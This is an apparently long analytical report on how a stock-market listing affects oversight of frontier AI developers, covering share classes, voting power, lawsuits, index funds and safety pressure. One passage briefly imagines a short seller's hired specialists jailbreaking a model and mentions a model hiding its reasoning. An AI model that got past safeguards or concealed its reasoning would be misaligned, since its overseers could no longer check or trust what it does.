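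Listed companies may soon be allowed to report half-yearly instead of quarterly, under a plan that would make a real difference at companies growing as fast as frontier AI developers. With half-yearly reports, Anthropic's investors would have seen a single operating loss of $0.70 billion for January to June 2026, and would not have seen that the company made a profit in the second quarter. They would have waited until 2027 for any figure that included the third quarter. A company could still report quarterly if its investors insisted, but the rules would not require it.

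### Analysts, short sellers and journalists

Analysts at banks and research firms estimate what a company's shares are worth. They read its filings, question its managers and publish ratings. Their criticism can lower the share price but does little for their careers. In the fraud cases, analysts who exposed a company were less likely to be demoted than others following the same company, but no more likely to be promoted.

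Analysts have written mostly about money and control in the new listings. The National Law Review describes an early independent rating of SpaceX, which was neutral because the analyst thought the share price already reflected much of the company's potential growth. *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), which the research firm PitchBook published in June, months before Anthropic listed, treated governance as a factor in the company's valuation. It scored Anthropic 8.0 for governance and expected a final score between 5.5 and 8.5 once the prospectus showed whether the founders would keep control and whether the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors, would keep its status. The answers matter for safety because they determine who could stop a release, but they don't show how the models behave.

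Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, urged investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. This is a good question to ask managers on a results call, but they can easily say yes whether or not it is true. Investors will learn the true answer only when sales disappoint and a model fails its tests in the same quarter.

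Short sellers, unlike most investors, profit when a share price falls. Someone who thinks Anthropic is overvalued at $97 can borrow a share, sell it, and buy it back later to return it. If the price has fallen to $70 by then, the short seller keeps $27, less fees. Private shares are hard to borrow, so companies mostly attract these critics by listing. Short sellers often hide their role in exposing a scandal, because companies may sue them or cut them off from information. Dyck and colleagues therefore credited them with a discovery whenever bets against a company jumped far above the previous year's level in the three months before a scandal. This method probably makes the 14.5% in the table too high.

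A short seller could in principle investigate a model's safety. Anyone can pay to use Claude, and a fund with a large bet against Anthropic could hire specialists to break through its safeguards and publish what they find. That would be a new kind of safety testing that the developer doesn't pay for. The fund would profit only if other investors cared about the result. A jailbreak that frightened large customers might lower the share price, while evidence that a model hides its reasoning might not.

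Journalists can gain from exposing a company even if its share price doesn't move, so they are the most useful of these watchers for people outside the market. A reporter who exposes a company is more likely than colleagues at the same newspaper to get a better job. But reporters have no right to see a company's internal information, and with a private company they depend on leaks, as the confusion over OpenAI's revenue showed.

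### Employees

Employees are the largest single source in the table, and they probably matter even more at an AI developer than the table suggests. Test results, training errors and arguments over whether to release a model stay inside the company unless it publishes them or someone discloses them. One of the cases in the fraud study, at the power company Northeast Utilities, began with an employee who was trying to keep up safety standards and ran into misconduct by managers. A safety researcher at an AI developer could easily end up in the same position.

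Of the employee whistleblowers whom Dyck and colleagues could name, 82% alleged that they were fired, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly altered as a result. In 45% of employee cases, the whistleblower stayed anonymous. Several whistleblowers said they would not do it again.

Financial rewards do a great deal to encourage employees to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who reports a fraud against the US government can collect between 15% and 30% of what the government recovers, and the successful claimants in the sample received $46.7 million on average. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where companies bill the government heavily, compared with 14% in other industries. The act doesn't require the company to be listed, so an employee of an unlisted developer could have the same incentive if the developer lied to a government department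 about a model in order to get paid.

The legal protection that comes with a public listing shows less effect. After Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees who report fraud at listed companies. The researchers found no evidence that this protection led more employees to come forward, but their sample ends in 2004, only about two years after the act passed. The sample also predates the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the other main US law on reporting securities violations.

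Staff at private developers can also report concerns to the SEC. In 2024 the agency received a complaint about OpenAI's confidentiality agreements, although OpenAI was not publicly traded. Such agreements matter because whistleblower protections do little for employees who believe they have signed away the right to speak.

### Can people who read accounts judge a model?

Auditors and analysts mostly can't check a developer's claims about how much AI is speeding up its own research, and lack of training is only part of the reason. Auditors compare a company's records with detailed accounting rules that define a correct figure, and no comparable rules exist for these claims. METR's specialists saw Anthropic's internal data and still came away with a wide range of estimates, so an analyst with only a prospectus and an hour's call with managers won't do better.

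Investors can still punish misconduct that they did not discover and could not have assessed. In the earlier fraud sample, 35% of the Rule 10b-5 cases concerned a company that had kept quiet about breaking some other law. For example, the Justice Department charged the auction house Sotheby's with fixing prices after a long investigation of the art market. Shareholders then sued because Sotheby's had not told them that its revenue depended on the scheme. Nobody had falsified the accounts, and the shareholders didn't need to know anything about auctions to sue.

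The same could happen with AI if a specialist, an employee or a government agency finds that a developer misdescribed a dangerous model, the share price falls, and shareholders sue over the misleading statement. Financial watchers would then penalize a misstatement that others had discovered. In Asia Times, Marta Khomyn gives the example of Countrywide, a mortgage lender that paid $600 million to settle claims that it had failed to disclose the mounting risks of its subprime loans. For this to work in AI, somebody with technical knowledge first needs inside access to the developer. Industry regulators made 13% of the discoveries in the fraud study, often while inspecting something other than the accounts. How far that finding applies to AI depends on whether any agency gets comparable powers over developers.

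### SpaceX's attempt to keep investors from suing together

Shareholders' lawyers rarely uncover a fraud, but they recover most of the money that investors get back afterwards. Labaton's *SpaceX's IPO Asks Investors to Surrender More Than They Realize* reports that in 2024 class actions returned $3.7 billion to investors, while SEC enforcement recovered $345 million. Labaton represents shareholders in such suits and has an interest in the comparison, but the gap is more than tenfold. An investor who lost $2,000 can't afford to sue a giant company alone, but a million such investors have lost $2 billion together, and a law firm will work for years without pay for a chance at a share of that money.

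Until September 2025, a company would have had trouble listing if its rules forced shareholders to bring claims in arbitration, a private hearing before a paid arbitrator instead of a judge. The SEC's staff would not clear such a company's prospectus. The SEC then dropped that objection. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer to Implement the SEC's New* (2026), the agency reasoned that federal law generally favours arbitration agreements and that its own job was to make sure companies disclosed them. It took no position on whether any particular clause would hold up in court.

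SpaceX used this opening nine months later. Its bylaws, as described in its amended prospectus (*S-1/A*), require shareholders to bring almost all claims in the Texas Business Court, including claims under federal securities law. But only federal courts can hear suits under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, including those under Rule 10b-5. If a judge refuses for that reason to send a case to the Texas court, and the refusal survives every appeal, the case goes to arbitration. A federal judge in Houston may hear it only if the courts also refuse to order arbitration.

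Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* argues that SpaceX is deliberately using the clause to send the most important fraud claims to arbitration. The clause looks like an ordinary choice of court, but SpaceX's lawyers know that federal courts have exclusive authority over those claims, so the effect is predictable. SpaceX says it believes the Texas court can hear the claims, but admits that its position is untested.

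The ban on class actions may matter more than the choice of court, because it applies in every court. Shareholders have to sue individually and without a jury. They may also sue on the company's behalf, but only with a stake of at least 3%, worth about $53 billion at the offer price. SpaceX acknowledges that for small claims the added cost could exceed what the shareholder might win.

Pension funds objected before the listing, but investors still bought the shares. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), the funds wrote that to their knowledge no major US company had gone public on such terms, and that the clause shields SpaceX from "the deterrents of sound judicial review".

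The clause could still fail. Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* reports that lawyers are certain somebody will challenge it, and that it could backfire by exposing SpaceX to a flood of individual arbitrations. Consumer Finance Monitor adds that very few courts have considered a class-action ban that is separate from an arbitration agreement, and those few disagree. Until a court rules, anyone who wants to sue has to plan for years of argument about where the case belongs. Khomyn's case for listing depends on the threat of investor lawsuits, and that threat is therefore weakest at SpaceX, which also has to tell investors the least about its AI.

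Anthropic would find it harder to do the same because it is a Delaware company, and Delaware forbids its companies to require arbitration of internal corporate claims. The D&O Diary's *SpaceX's IPO Filing and the Expanding Use of Litigation Deterrence Provisions* (2026) explains that Delaware companies commonly use a milder limit, requiring claims about a share offering to go to federal court. The state's supreme court upheld this practice in 2020, and it still lets investors sue as a group. A company could argue that the federal law favouring arbitration overrides Delaware's ban, and if a court agreed, Anthropic and every other Delaware company could try SpaceX's approach.

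## How much power do public shareholders get?

Shareholders who can't easily sue a company can still vote or sell. An ordinary share gives its owner one vote in the election of directors, who appoint and can dismiss the chief executive. The owner also votes on major changes, such as a merger, and on proposals from other shareholders. Most of those proposals are only advisory, so the board may ignore one even if it wins a majority of the vote. An owner who dislikes the outcome can sell, and if enough owners do, the share price falls, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise money or pay its staff in shares.

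Besides votes, a share normally carries economic rights, meaning a claim on dividends and on whatever is left if the company is wound up. Anthropic has almost completely separated these rights from votes.

### Anthropic's five classes

The table is based on the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed two days before trading began. A "general vote" is one open to shareholders at large.

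| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and other shareholders | General votes, one vote per share, 49.9% in total | Full |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | General votes, 50.1% of the total | None |
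| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | None |

Anthropic sold only Class A shares to the public. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the general vote fills three of the board's seven seats and the Trust fills the other four. The founders' 50.1% of the general vote and the Trust's majority of the board therefore can't be added together, as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out. The founders can outvote everyone else on three seats, and the public has no vote on the other four.

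Anthropic warned that Class A holders generally cannot affect the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote", as quoted by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Earlier investors had a say in the arrangement. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company asked existing shareholders to approve the founders' special share. Investors deciding whether to buy in November could only accept the arrangement or not buy.

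Class A votes could become decisive in two situations. In the first, most of the founders can't agree on how to use the Class F share, so its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes and the Class A majority wins. In the second, the Class F share disappears because fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their company for 90 days. Class A holders would then choose three directors, but the Trust would still choose four, because its share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz notes, however, that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

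Anthropic is also a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. Controlled companies don't need a majority of independent directors or fully independent pay and nominating committees, though they still need an independent audit committee. The requirements they can skip exist largely to protect small shareholders from managers who choose their own supervisors.

### What the buyers' votes add up to

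Anthropic's value of $1.5 trillion at the offer price implies about 18 billion shares, and the 980 million shares in the original offering are 5.4% of them. Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the general vote, so the buyers would have about 2.7% of it if all 18 billion shares were Class A.

That figure is too low. Bercea, in *Anthropic IPO*, gives two share counts from the final prospectus. The larger, about 18.14 billion, includes options and other shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued, and nobody can vote those. Only 13.22 billion shares actually existed after the offering. (The two counts also explain why newspapers valued Anthropic at $1.75 trillion when the shares closed at $97 in November, while MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) valued it at $1.58 trillion when they closed at $121 on 3 December.)

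Many of Anthropic's 13.22 billion shares are Class N, which have no vote. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, Amazon holds 1.94 billion Class N shares and Google holds 1.77 billion. Anthropic put another 847 million into its Public Benefit Fund. The private sale alongside the IPO added 313 million, according to Anthropic (2026), and about 193 million of those went to companies other than Google. Subtracting those 193 million and the Amazon, Google and fund holdings from the total leaves at most about 8.5 billion Class A shares.

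| Shares counted | Buyers' part of them | Buyers' part of the general vote |
|---|---|---|
| 18.14 billion, including promised shares | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| 13.22 billion in existence | 7.4% | 3.7% |
| About 8.5 billion Class A | 11.6% | 5.8% |
| About 8.6 billion Class A, after the banks bought 147 million more | 13.1% | 6.5% |

The last row is the best estimate for everyone who bought in the IPO, though it may be slightly low if some other early investors also hold Class N. The correction more than doubles the buyers' voting power but gives them no more influence, because 6.5% can't outvote 50.1%. Bercea reports that individual investors received under 20% of the offering, which comes to little more than 1% of the general vote.

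The founders hold more than 50.1% of the general vote because they also own ordinary Class A shares, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO* (2026) puts at 1.67 billion, or 12.6% of the company. These are about a fifth of all Class A shares and bring the founders' total to roughly 60% of the general vote, enough to win even if every other voting shareholder opposed them.

The public's portion of the Class A vote will grow as early investors sell, but those sales can dilute the votes of people who have already bought. Class N shares generally turn into Class A when their holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its whole stake on the market, the same 49.9% would be divided among 1.94 billion more votes, and the IPO buyers' portion would fall from 6.5% to about 5.3%.

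### Founder control elsewhere

Other listed developers give their founders control more simply, through shares with extra votes. Meta's ordinary shares carry one vote each and a second class carries ten. Mark Zuckerberg holds enough of the second class to cast about 61% of the votes while owning about 13% of the company. At Alphabet, Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half the votes in the same way, and the company also sells shares with no vote. SpaceX listed with extra votes for Elon Musk, who already controlled the company. Before its merger with xAI, he held about 42% of the shares and 79% of the votes, according to company filings with the US communications regulator.

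Ten-vote shares usually lose their extra votes when a founder sells them. Zuckerberg therefore has to keep a large stake in Meta to stay in control, and he loses a lot of money if Meta does badly. But Lichtenberg calculates that Anthropic's founders could give away 98% of their shares and keep their say over the Class F share, and each has pledged to give away 80%. Giving away shares weakens their financial interest in a high share price, which may help a company that has promised to put safety before profit. It also removes one of the few ways shareholders' losses would hurt the people making decisions. Anthropic does require most of its founders to agree, whereas Meta and SpaceX each have one man who can outvote everyone else.

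Unequal voting rights have become common among newly listed companies. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* found that the proportion of US companies listing with them rose from about 10% in 2000 to about 35% in 2025. The finance professor Jay Ritter, whose data Lichtenberg quotes, found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in 2025 had them.

Investors often object to these structures, but there is little evidence that they lose money because of them. Ritter found that technology companies with multiple share classes beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. Unequal votes may not have caused the higher returns, because founders with the most promising companies are best placed to demand such votes. Adams (2026), in *The Governance of Dual Class Firms*, considers the research on the value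 of these structures inconclusive, and found no evidence that chief executives of such companies stay in office longer. All of this work concerns whether shareholders do well financially, and a company can make its investors rich while giving them no way to question what it does.

### Votes on AI

Shareholders have already tried to use their votes to influence AI developers, mostly through proposals asking for reports. These votes took place before either SpaceX or Anthropic listed.

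| Company and meeting | What the proposal asked for | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | A report on the risk of AI-generated misinformation | about 21% |
| Amazon, May 2024 | A board committee on AI and human rights | about 10% |
| Meta, May 2024 | A report on the risk of AI-generated misinformation | about 17% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | A report on the risk of AI-generated misinformation | about 18% |
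| Microsoft, December 2024 | A report on how it obtains data to train AI | about 36% |

The totals for Meta and Alphabet are misleading because they include the founders' votes. Companies don't publish those separately, so outsiders assume that the founders voted with management. On that basis, Arjuna Capital, the investment firm that filed both proposals, calculated that the other shareholders cast about 53% of their votes for the Meta proposal, which officially lost by five to one, and about 45% for the Alphabet proposal.

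Microsoft and Amazon give every share one vote, and no shareholder controls either company. If a third of the votes at either company go against the board's position, the result can embarrass the directors, and those who ignore it risk losing support when they are up for re-election. Meta's directors don't face that risk, because Zuckerberg has enough votes to re-elect them by himself.

These proposals were requests for information, and none would have stopped a developer from training or releasing a model. This is partly because US rules let companies exclude shareholder proposals about "ordinary business". A request for a report on a broad social risk has a fair chance of reaching the ballot, while an instruction to delay a particular model would probably count as interference in management.

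### A narrower right to propose

The SEC has made it harder to file a proposal. Under its 2020 amendments, a shareholder must have held $25,000 of shares for one year, $15,000 for two years or $2,000 for three. Someone who bought $2,000 of Anthropic shares on the first day could not file a proposal until November 2029. Even a buyer with $25,000 would have to wait until November 2027, and Anthropic may release several generations of models in the meantime.

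The amendments also raised the support a proposal needs before shareholders can file it again soon: 5% after one vote, 15% after two and 25% after three or more. The SEC counts the founders' votes in these percentages. Arjuna's figures imply that other shareholders cast about 31% of the votes at Meta in 2024. A proposal there would need about four-fifths of those votes to reach the 25% threshold, compared with a quarter of the votes at Microsoft.

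In the past, a company that wanted to leave out a shareholder proposal usually asked the SEC's staff whether they would object, and sometimes they did. In November 2025 the staff said they would stop answering most such requests for the meeting season running to September 2026. A company only had to tell them that it had a reasonable basis for leaving the proposal out, and a shareholder who disagreed had to go to court. A month earlier, SEC chairman Paul Atkins had suggested in a speech that Delaware law may give shareholders no right to put non-binding proposals to a vote. If so, companies could exclude nearly every proposal of the kind in the table.

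Texas lets companies set a stricter limit. Under a 2025 law, a listed company based there can choose to accept proposals only from shareholders who hold at least $1 million or 3% of its shares and who canvass the holders of at least 67% of the voting power. Large pension funds can meet the first condition but will find the second expensive. SpaceX is a Texas company, so it has this option.

### Owners who don't watch and can't leave

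Even where shareholders have real votes, most have little reason to use them well. A person with $2,000 in Anthropic owns about 16 shares. Reading the prospectus would take days, and one small holder's vote would almost never change the result. It makes sense for that person to spend the time on something else, and millions of small holders do. Individual investors in US companies usually vote less than a third of their shares.

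Large funds could do the reading for them. But many of the largest are index funds, which hold whatever companies are on a published list and charge very low fees. Anthropic will join one of these lists, the Nasdaq-100, on 21 December. According to Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026), products with more than $800 billion in assets track the index. New companies used to wait months for a place, but MarketWatch reports that they can now join after only 15 trading days because index providers relaxed their rules before SpaceX's IPO.

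The funds will have to buy regardless of the price or the company's conduct. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a JPMorgan estimate of more than $12 billion of purchases, twice the figure Inquisitr reports. At the 3 December price, either sum would buy between 50 million and 100 million shares, carrying 0.3% to 0.6% of the general vote.

An index fund can't punish a developer by selling its shares, because the fund would then no longer match its index. A saver can leave the fund, but only by giving up its other companies too. The fund's manager can still vote and talk to the developer. In *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (2019), the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst argue that fund managers have little incentive to do either well.

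Their argument is based on fees. Suppose an index fund charges 0.1% a year and holds $10 billion of a developer's shares. Its staff spend months investigating the company and persuade it to make a change that raises its value by 1%. The fund's investors gain $100 million, while the manager earns an extra $100,000 a year, which might not pay for one analyst. Rival funds that hold the same index gain just as much without doing any work, so the manager can't use the success to attract customers. Managers also want to sell pension services to the companies whose shares they vote, which gives them a reason to avoid quarrels.

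Bebchuk and Hirst found that the three largest index managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, each employed a few dozen people at most to oversee their holdings in thousands of companies. In related work, they estimated that the three cast about a quarter of the votes at large US companies. If all three side with the board against a shareholder proposal, it needs about two-thirds of the remaining votes to win a majority.

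Index managers can set general policies, for example that a board should have someone responsible for AI safety, and apply them everywhere with little effort instead of investigating every company. This works for things that an outsider can check in a public document. But a fund can't use such policies to find out whether a developer's safety tests are any good, which is more important and which specialists with inside access have struggled to determine.

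### Would an owner of the whole market restrain AI?

Some legal scholars think index funds have a reason to restrain dangerous companies because they own shares in so many others. In *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020), Madison Condon argues that a fund invested across the whole market also bears the damage that one of its companies does to the rest. Her main example is climate change. An investor who owns only an oil company may profit from its emissions, but one who also owns insurers, farms and coastal property loses money on those. It can therefore make sense for a diversified investor to press the oil company to produce less, even at a cost to the oil company's shareholders.

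Jeffrey Gordon's *Systematic Stewardship* (2022) argues more narrowly that index managers should spend less effort on improving individual companies and more on reducing risks that companies share, such as climate change and financial crises. Owning many companies protects an investor from the failure of any one of them but not from a shock that hits them all.

AI seems to fit the argument well. Suppose a fund has a 1% stake in Anthropic worth $16 billion, and 1% stakes in all other listed companies worth $600 billion in total. Anthropic could hold back a model that might help criminals attack banks, at a cost of 10% of its value. The fund would lose $1.6 billion on its Anthropic shares, but it would still gain overall if the delay spared its other holdings an expected loss of 0.3%, or $1.8 billion. Someone who owned only Anthropic shares would take the 10% loss without that benefit. The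 fund would also lose less than that shareholder if customers moved to a rival, because it probably owns shares in the rival too.

The same breadth gives the fund reasons to want AI developed faster. Anthropic has promised at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $47.2 billion to Microsoft for computing, according to Bercea. Lichtenberg reports that cloud marketplaces run by those companies brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and they keep a fee on each sale. A short delay in AI development wouldn't cancel the contracts, but a long one would threaten future orders and perhaps Anthropic's ability to pay. An index fund owns shares in these suppliers and in thousands of companies that hope to cut costs by using AI, so it might easily conclude that slowing down would cost its investors more than it saved.

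The argument also leaves out harm to anyone who isn't a listed company. If an AI system lets employers replace workers, the workers lose wages while the employers' profits may rise, so a fund that owned the whole market could gain. The fund's interests are closest to the public's when an accident would damage businesses generally, such as a cyberattack that shut down payments. They match much less well on unemployment, surveillance or harm to users' mental health, unless voters or courts make companies pay for those harms. A catastrophe that killed large numbers of people would ruin every portfolio, but a fund manager can't reliably estimate its probability and would get little credit for preventing it.

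Large index managers have not behaved as Condon's argument predicts. Vanguard supported none of the roughly 400 environmental and social proposals at US companies in the 2024 season, and BlackRock supported about 4% of those it voted on worldwide in the year to June 2024. Bebchuk and Hirst's account of weak incentives explains this record better than the idea that managers want to protect the whole market.

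Index fund managers who tried to act on Condon's argument would also face legal risks. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their stakes in competing coal companies to reduce output. The three denied it, but in August 2025 a judge let most of the case proceed. If index fund managers pressed several AI developers to slow down together, they would risk the same accusation. In February 2025, the SEC's staff also said that a large shareholder who pressures a company's managers, for example by tying its votes for directors to a demand, may lose the right to use a short disclosure form. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly stopped meeting companies while they worked out what the guidance allowed.

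A determined group of funds would still need enough votes to win. Index funds, pension funds and individual investors could together replace the board of Microsoft or Amazon, but the founders would outvote them at Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX.

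## Does a listing push a developer to put profit ahead of safety?

Founders who can't be outvoted can decide to hold back a model, but they can still lose staff, cheap capital and much of their own wealth if the share price falls. So far, this pressure has been hard to detect. Eleven days after Anthropic listed, it announced that it was delaying its next model for safety reasons, and its shares rose.

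### How a share price could affect a safety decision

Suppose a developer's safety team asks the chief executive to hold back a finished model for three months. Customers may go to a rival in the meantime, so investors sell and the share price falls. That fall, or the fear of it, could influence the chief executive's decision.

| Source of pressure | What happens | Does founder control block it? |
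|---|---|---|
| Dismissal or takeover | Shareholders or a hostile buyer replace the directors | Yes |
| Staff paid in shares | Employees lose wealth, and may object or leave | No |
| New capital | The company has to sell more shares to raise the same sum | No |
| Quarterly expectations | Missing a forecast makes the price fall sharply | Only the risk of dismissal |
| Lawsuits | Investors sue over statements that turn out to be misleading | No |

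Founder control protects best against dismissal and takeovers. Anthropic's founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust together fill every board seat, so nobody could take over the company by buying shares on the market. Microsoft and Amazon have no such protection, but hardly any buyer could afford them.

Staff have a large financial stake in the share price. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) puts the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at $232 billion. That averages about $44 million each, or at most about $17 million if the figure includes the seven founders' stakes of more than $20 billion each. Either way, a 10% fall in the share price would cost the average employee more than a million dollars on paper. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches law at Harvard, told NPR that founders and employees could "basically ally" against the Trust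 in a fight over whether to delay a model.

Economists have a similar worry about companies in general. *Production and externalities* (Chen and Wittry, 2026) gives the example of drug companies that market opioids aggressively, at a cost to society far above any legal penalty. A summary of the paper explains that owners who find it expensive to monitor managers rely more on performance pay, which rewards profitable activities whether or not they harm other people.

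But employees are also more independent when they can sell their shares. An employee of a private company often has to wait for the company to arrange a sale. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit papers threatened departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. OpenAI dropped the threat after journalists exposed it, and said it had never carried it out. A company has much less power over someone who can sell on the Nasdaq. Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading. People with a few million dollars in the bank can afford to resign over a model they think is dangerous.

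The cost of new capital matters most to a developer that has to keep raising it. To raise $50 billion, Anthropic would have to sell about 417 million shares at $120 each but about 556 million at $90, which would dilute existing owners more. It doesn't need the money yet, because the offering, the banks' extra shares and the private sale raised $119.5 billion in total (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*), comfortably more than the $70.7 billion of commitments due within twelve months of September. But it could need to raise more to meet the much larger payments due by 2030.

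Investors might also pay less for the shares from the start because the company has promised to balance their returns against a public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that some would, particularly if the company's dispute with the Pentagon drew attention to that promise. On the other hand, SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* argued that a listing would make Anthropic less dependent on Google and Amazon for money. That would be a real gain, although Anthropic still relies on both for computing.

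Quarterly earnings expectations put the most pressure on timing. Analysts forecast each quarter's earnings, and a company's shares can fall sharply if it misses the forecast even slightly. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), the business-school professors Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel recall that eBay's shares fell 22% after it missed the forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent. Anthropic will soon face a decision about timing. It has said it may extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, and it will probably publish its first annual results as a listed company within weeks of that.

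The risk of shareholder lawsuits could push a listed developer toward either profit or safety. Investors can't sue merely because a company delayed a product, but they could if it had promised a release date that it no longer expected to meet. A developer can avoid that by promising less. Investors could also sue under Rule 10b-5 if a developer called a model safe while knowing otherwise, so a cautious lawyer might prefer to delay the release.

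### Private investors press too

Developers face much of the pressure to put profit ahead of safety even while they are private. The journalist Kevin Roose, quoted in Futurism, expects listings to make it much harder for developers to slow down, but he also says that slowing down was "already going to be hard" because they had raised enormous sums privately.

In 2025, the Japanese investment company SoftBank used its money to change OpenAI's legal structure. It agreed to lead a $40 billion investment, which could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not finish restructuring by the end of the year. OpenAI had previously capped the profits investors could receive. The restructuring, which it completed that October, gave them ordinary shares instead, although OpenAI's nonprofit kept its power to appoint the directors.

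An investor who is about to provide $20 billion can write conditions into a contract. No buyer in Anthropic's IPO has that kind of influence. A listing replaces a few such investors with a great many shareholders who can't negotiate and, if unhappy, can only sell their shares. It also adds a share price that everyone at the company can check every few minutes.

Private developers also make their staff rich. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion. An earlier sale, at a valuation of about $86 billion, was pending in November 2023 when the board dismissed Sam Altman, which put the sale at risk. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, investors lobbied for Altman's return, and he was back within five days. The episode shows that employees with a stake in a private company can defeat its directors.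 It doesn't prove that staff chose money over safety, because many were no doubt loyal to Altman and the board had not said that it was acting over a particular safety decision.

Competition puts pressure on private companies as well as listed ones. Rogelberg describes the "code red" that Altman declared at OpenAI in late 2025, after Google released its Gemini 3 model. Although OpenAI was not publicly listed, it hurried to improve its products for eight weeks and postponed other projects, including advertising. Altman expected to declare a code red once or twice a year for a long time.

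### What developers gave up while private

If private ownership makes restraint easier, private developers should have passed up some profitable opportunities. They have, at least three times in 2026.

In February, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models because it objected to fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. It lost a contract worth up to $200 million, less than four days of its revenue that quarter. The Pentagon retaliated in March by labelling Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which could cost the company more because it threatened its business with other government contractors. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic was still fighting the label in court when it published its prospectus.

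In April, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before criminals had similar tools. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that the company was worried because the model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities and wrote programs to exploit them, sometimes for less than $50 a run. Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales before releasing a model of the same class to the public in June, with extra safeguards.

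In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Reuters, 28 September). Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in tests of alignment, or whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI lost the money it had spent on that version and some weeks of sales before it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

These decisions cost money, though none threatened the company's survival. Other restrictions that year don't count as restraint, because the developers didn't choose them. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that OpenAI limited early access to GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, and that the government had earlier made Anthropic restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

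Private developers also loosened their promises to pause. In an earlier version of its safety policy, Anthropic promised to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, reports that Anthropic now promises only to consider pausing if its competitors do the same, and that OpenAI attached similar conditions. Anthropic made the change in February, nine months before it listed. It may already have been thinking about future shareholders. If so, a listing starts to affect a developer well before the first trade, and simply comparing the developer's behavior before and after it lists will miss that effect.

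### What listed developers have held back

Alphabet has the longest record, which includes both restraint and retreat from it. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its work on Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage, after about 4,000 employees signed a petition against it. Later that year it dropped its bid for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its new AI principles. The second decision is weaker evidence of restraint, because Google also lacked some of the required security certifications and might well have lost the bid.

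Google's employees were receiving shares in a listed company when they campaigned against Project Maven, so owning shares doesn't always make staff favour the profitable choice. But in February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons.

Google announced a chatbot, LaMDA, in May 2021 but declined to open it to the public. It cited safety and accuracy among its reasons, and it also had a reputation to protect. OpenAI, a private company with much less to lose, released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google declared a "code red" and presented a rival called Bard in February 2023. Bard made a factual mistake in a promotional video, and Alphabet, Google's listed parent company, lost about $100 billion of market value in a day.

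Alphabet's shareholders couldn't have forced Larry Page and Sergey Brin to release LaMDA, because the founders could outvote them. The company changed course because a competitor launched a product. Its shares fell when investors reacted to a hurried product. The episode doesn't fit well with the theory that stock markets make developers rush, though investors were probably also worried that Google was falling behind.

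Less is known about how SpaceX would act on a bad test result. Shortly before SpaceX listed, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that xAI had no procedure linking a breach of its safety thresholds to a decision about release. The safety framework therefore gave managers no firm reason to stop a release. The reviewers also couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, could halt a release without senior executives' agreement.

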